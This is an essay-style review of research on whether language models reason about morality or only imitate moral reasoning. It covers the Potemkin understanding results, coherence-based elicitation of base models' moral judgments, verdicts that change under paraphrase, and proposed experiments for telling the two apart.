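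Research on language suggests a reason to expect language models to imitate moral reasoning well. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), by Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, distinguishes formal linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language in the world. Functional competence draws on other abilities, such as reasoning and understanding what people intend. The two can be separate in people, since some patients with severe damage to the brain's language areas can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems. Mahowald and colleagues found language models much stronger in formal than in functional competence.

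So a well-written answer about the dying patient is good evidence of formal competence but weak evidence of other abilities. The distinction removes one argument for moral competence, but it doesn't show that a fluent model lacks those abilities.

### Reasoning learned by copying

Shao and Cheng (2025), in *CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint*, argue more directly that models imitate reasoning. ("CoT" means chain of thought, the steps a model writes before its answer.) They compare training on human texts to training a robot to copy an expert's movements. In their view, telling a model to think step by step makes it produce text like the worked explanations it has seen, and this text often reaches the right answer because similar explanations did.

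Their demanding standard for true reasoning includes combining known ideas in new ways, working with abstract symbols, understanding causes, noticing and correcting inconsistencies, and applying principles to new kinds of problems. They think a model can add three-digit numbers by copying how people carry digits, but would probably fail in a radically different number system.

The paper is purely theoretical, and its main inference is doubtful because how someone learned a skill doesn't determine what they learned. Children learn to carry digits by copying a teacher, and most can eventually add numbers they have never seen. A system that predicts explanations well enough may likewise have to learn the method they describe. Shao and Cheng's prediction that models will do poorly on structurally new problems is also now hard to defend for mathematics, though success there doesn't show that models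 reason well about values.

Requiring logical consistency also settles the question by definition. If true reasoning includes detecting and correcting inconsistencies even in new contexts, then a model that contradicts itself about the dying patient isn't truly reasoning, and neither are most people much of the time.

### Explaining a concept and misapplying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) provide experimental evidence in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that a short exam can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, so examiners can choose questions that nobody with one of those misunderstandings would get right. For example, someone who can define a haiku clearly can almost always recognise one. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a model can pass the same exam without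 understanding the concept. The researchers call this false appearance of understanding a potemkin, after the fake Potemkin villages.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then measured how often a model misapplied a concept it had defined correctly. In a separate test, a model produced an example or a counterexample of a concept and later had to say which it was. The table gives error rates for four of the models, calculated from the published scores.

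| Model | Misclassified examples | Failed to produce an example | Failed to edit one correctly | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |

(The published score for classification is 0.55 on average, but 1 on that scale means guessing, so the models were wrong about 27% of the time.)

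Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting versions of the same concept. That fits GPT-4o, which rejected its own examples almost a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 made about as many mistakes but hardly ever contradicted itself, so its errors look more like a consistent misunderstanding. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Still, a test of consistency alone would have made R1 look as if it understood the concepts.

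The study supports the idea that a good explanation is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. A model might explain informed consent perfectly and then approve of a doctor who ignores it. But none of the 32 concepts was moral, the models are now old, and the researchers used examples rather than a comparison group to show that people wouldn't make the same mistakes. People also fail to apply concepts they can explain. For instance, many can define the sunk cost fallacy but still sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket.

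### Moral judgments in base models

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used a method called Internal Coherence Maximization to extract orderly sets of moral judgments from four base models without telling them what people think. This should have been hard if the models' moral answers were only loosely connected phrases.

The method takes a collection of moral claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and looks for the set of true and false labels that fits together best. It scores a set of labels in two ways. The first is mutual predictability:

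sum over all claims of log P(label of this claim, given the claim and all the other labelled claims)

where P is the model's own probability. The score is high if the model finds each label easy to predict from the rest. The second part is a penalty for contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The program starts with a few random labels, proposes changes and resolves contradictions as it goes. It keeps a change if the score improves, and sometimes keeps one that lowers the score so that it doesn't get stuck.

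The search uses no human labels, but its results agreed with people's judgments at least 81% of the time for all four models on a large collection of everyday norms. When asked directly, the smallest Llama model had done only slightly better than guessing. On the ETHICS benchmark, Mistral-7B's agreement rose from 67% to 96% on common-sense morality, but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant.

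These results are evidence of some order behind a base model's moral answers. A search for coherence found something close to ordinary moral opinion, when it could have found an arbitrary pattern. Alizadeh and colleagues note that methods based on consistency alone often find arbitrary patterns, because an irrelevant feature of the text can satisfy the constraints. Logical consistency can't distinguish a set of labels from its exact reverse, so the result must depend mostly on mutual predictability.

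It is less clear that the judgments belong to the model in any stronger sense. The program made the labels coherent by comparing hundreds of claims at once, which a model does not do when it answers one question about the dying patient. The labels could also reflect knowledge of what people tend to approve of, which a model would also need to imitate moral reasoning well. Both test collections are public, so the models may have seen parts of them in training. ETHICS also excludes ambiguous cases, so it contains few of the contested questions on which models contradict themselves most.

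Another of the study's results needs more caution. The method reduced errors on statements about human rights from about 12% to 4%. But some of the statements make factual claims, for example that members of a certain group "are arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled". The expected answer is "false" for every group, including refugees, so the test would count a model as biased for answering "true", even if that answer was correct.

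### A hidden policy or no policy

Libert and colleagues describe two hypotheses about the models whose verdicts changed so much under paraphrase. The first is that a model has a hidden policy, a settled way of deciding such cases, and the wording introduces errors when researchers try to observe it. These errors might come from conflicting training goals or limits to the model's moral reasoning. The second is that the model has no policy beyond its inconsistent verdicts, because a next-token predictor's output inherently depends on the wording.

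Whether a model has a hidden policy affects what developers should do. If it does, training can target whatever obscures the policy, for example by teaching the model to ignore wording. Libert and colleagues argue that if it doesn't, training on outputs can't work even in principle, and developers can only restrict where they use the model and add outside controls.

Both hypotheses fit the existing data because, for each case, researchers can take the average rate over several paraphrases, call it the policy, and call the differences from that average errors. They could do this with any set of numbers, even random ones, so it doesn't show that a hidden policy exists. If one does, the rates under some wordings should at least predict the rates under others.

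Suppose the average rate has a variance of 0.06 across cases, and wording adds a variance of 0.02, independently for each wording. The correlation between two wordings across many cases is then 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02), or 0.75, so the rate under one wording predicts the rate under another well. If the variances were swapped, the correlation would be 0.25. A correlation of zero would mean that the content of the case had no stable effect.

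Models show some consistency. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, recommended the upgrade far less often as its price rose. Libert and colleagues accept that the verdicts have some structure, but say that a systematic bias on top of random variation isn't a coherent policy. The difference between their hypotheses is therefore partly one of degree. Whether a model is imitating moral reasoning may also depend on the subject, since several models scored highly on the chemical leak and badly on privacy.

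The way models work is also weak support for the second hypothesis. A system that receives only text can still give the same answer to different texts, as a calculator does for 2 + 3 and 3 + 2. People who read a question also have only its words to work from. Even if a model has no policy now, training might create one. Consistency training has already made models' factual answers depend less on a user's suggestions.

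### Changing verdicts and unchanging reasons

Researchers have treated opposite findings as signs of imitation. Libert and colleagues, who refer to the facsimile problem, worry that models' verdicts change when nothing relevant has changed. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* raises the concern that models' justifications hardly vary from one dilemma to another. Judge models rated the justifications by stage of moral development, and the average stage ranged only from 5.28 for the stolen food dilemma to 5.61 for the trolley problem.

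The findings are compatible because one concerns verdicts and the other concerns the style of the reasons. A model might say that the patient's dignity requires the doctor to spare her needless pain and, when the question is reworded, that her dignity requires the doctor to tell her the truth. The verdict has reversed, but a judge model would probably place both answers at the same high stage.

To avoid counting everything as imitation, researchers have to say beforehand what should stay the same and what should change. The verdict should stay the same when a dilemma is paraphrased. The facts an answer relies on should change from one dilemma to another, but the general principle need not. A committed Kantian would appeal to respect for persons in all six dilemmas, and nobody would take that as a sign of imitation.

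*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* also assumes that a model that really reasoned about morality would develop as people do, with larger models reaching higher stages and most answers falling at stage 4. There is no obvious reason to expect this of a system that learned from adults' writing. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns against dismissing a capacity because a model doesn't achieve it in a recognisably human way.

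The consistency of a model's answers is not enough to determine whether it is reasoning about morality or imitating moral reasoning. Following a trivial rule can produce perfectly consistent answers, and a thoughtful person may answer a hard question differently on different days.

### Tests that could decide

Better tests would separate three questions that the word "imitation" runs together.

| Question | Test | Result that would favor imitation |
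|---|---|---|
| Do verdicts follow the morally relevant facts? | New cases in which familiar wording points to the wrong verdict | Verdicts follow the wording |
| Do the stated reasons affect the verdict? | Change the reasons before the model reaches a verdict | Weak reasons work as well as strong ones if they sound as good |
| Is there a settled policy behind the verdicts? | Find an internal signal with some wordings and test it on others | The signal predicts verdicts only for the wordings used to find it |

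New cases matter because models have been trained on most of the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them. Haas and colleagues propose cases that are unlikely to be in the training data. One involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, according to UAB Reporter. They also propose changing relevant and irrelevant details one at a time. For example, a lie to a spouse is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but not if it is told on a Tuesday. For the dying patient, a researcher could describe a training exercise in which an actor plays her and a student doctor has to read out the comforting lie. Nobody is deceived, so a model that objects to the lie is probably reacting to the familiar wording.

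*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) scored models and people on five abilities: identifying the relevant facts, weighing them, connecting them to reasons, reaching a judgment and noticing missing information. On standard cases, GPT-4o beat people without expert training on four of the five. On new cases that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant details, several models did worse than people. An undated review by MINT Lab, *Language Model Moral Competence*, took this as evidence that models have learned the conclusions of moral reasoning without the process.

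Lazar, who worked on that study, now considers its twelve cases too few. Lazar reports that in a later test with 1,000 cases, models identified much the same relevant facts whether or not the researchers added irrelevant details. This weakens the earlier evidence for imitation, though finding the same facts twice doesn't show that they are the right ones or that the verdict depends on them. Lazar also acknowledges that the test may be too easy to distinguish between good models.

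Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, varied only whether prompts stated a person's demographic group or gave clues from which the model had to infer it. Models made harmful decisions 4.4 percentage points more often without the explicit label, and the difference remained when they inferred the group correctly. So part of the models' apparent fairness was a response to the label. People may also take more care when a label reminds them to, but the study's abstract reports no comparison with humans.

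The results of changing a model's stated reasons are hard to interpret. Suppose a model writes that the patient still has to say goodbye to her family, and a researcher changes this to say that she has already done so. If the model then becomes less likely to recommend telling her the truth, the reason had some effect, but a system that only continues text coherently would react the same way. The researcher could learn more by inserting a trivial reason in equally polished prose, such as that the patient has a library book to return. A model that weighs reasons should give this one very little weight.

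A researcher could look for an internal signal that predicts the model's verdicts on many questions, each asked in five wordings, and then test the signal on five new wordings. Suppose an unusual wording made the model recommend the lie. If the signal still favored the truth, that would support the view that the model has a hidden policy, which its answers reflect imperfectly. If the signal reversed along with the verdict, the wording would have changed the stance itself, as it would in a model with several stances or none.

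A signal can also predict verdicts without causing them, so the researcher would have to change the signal and see whether the verdicts change. If strengthening it made the model more likely to recommend the truth under all ten wordings, the policy would be more than an average the researcher had calculated. The policy could still be a crude rule against lying, and only the new cases would show whether it responds to the reasons lying is wrong.
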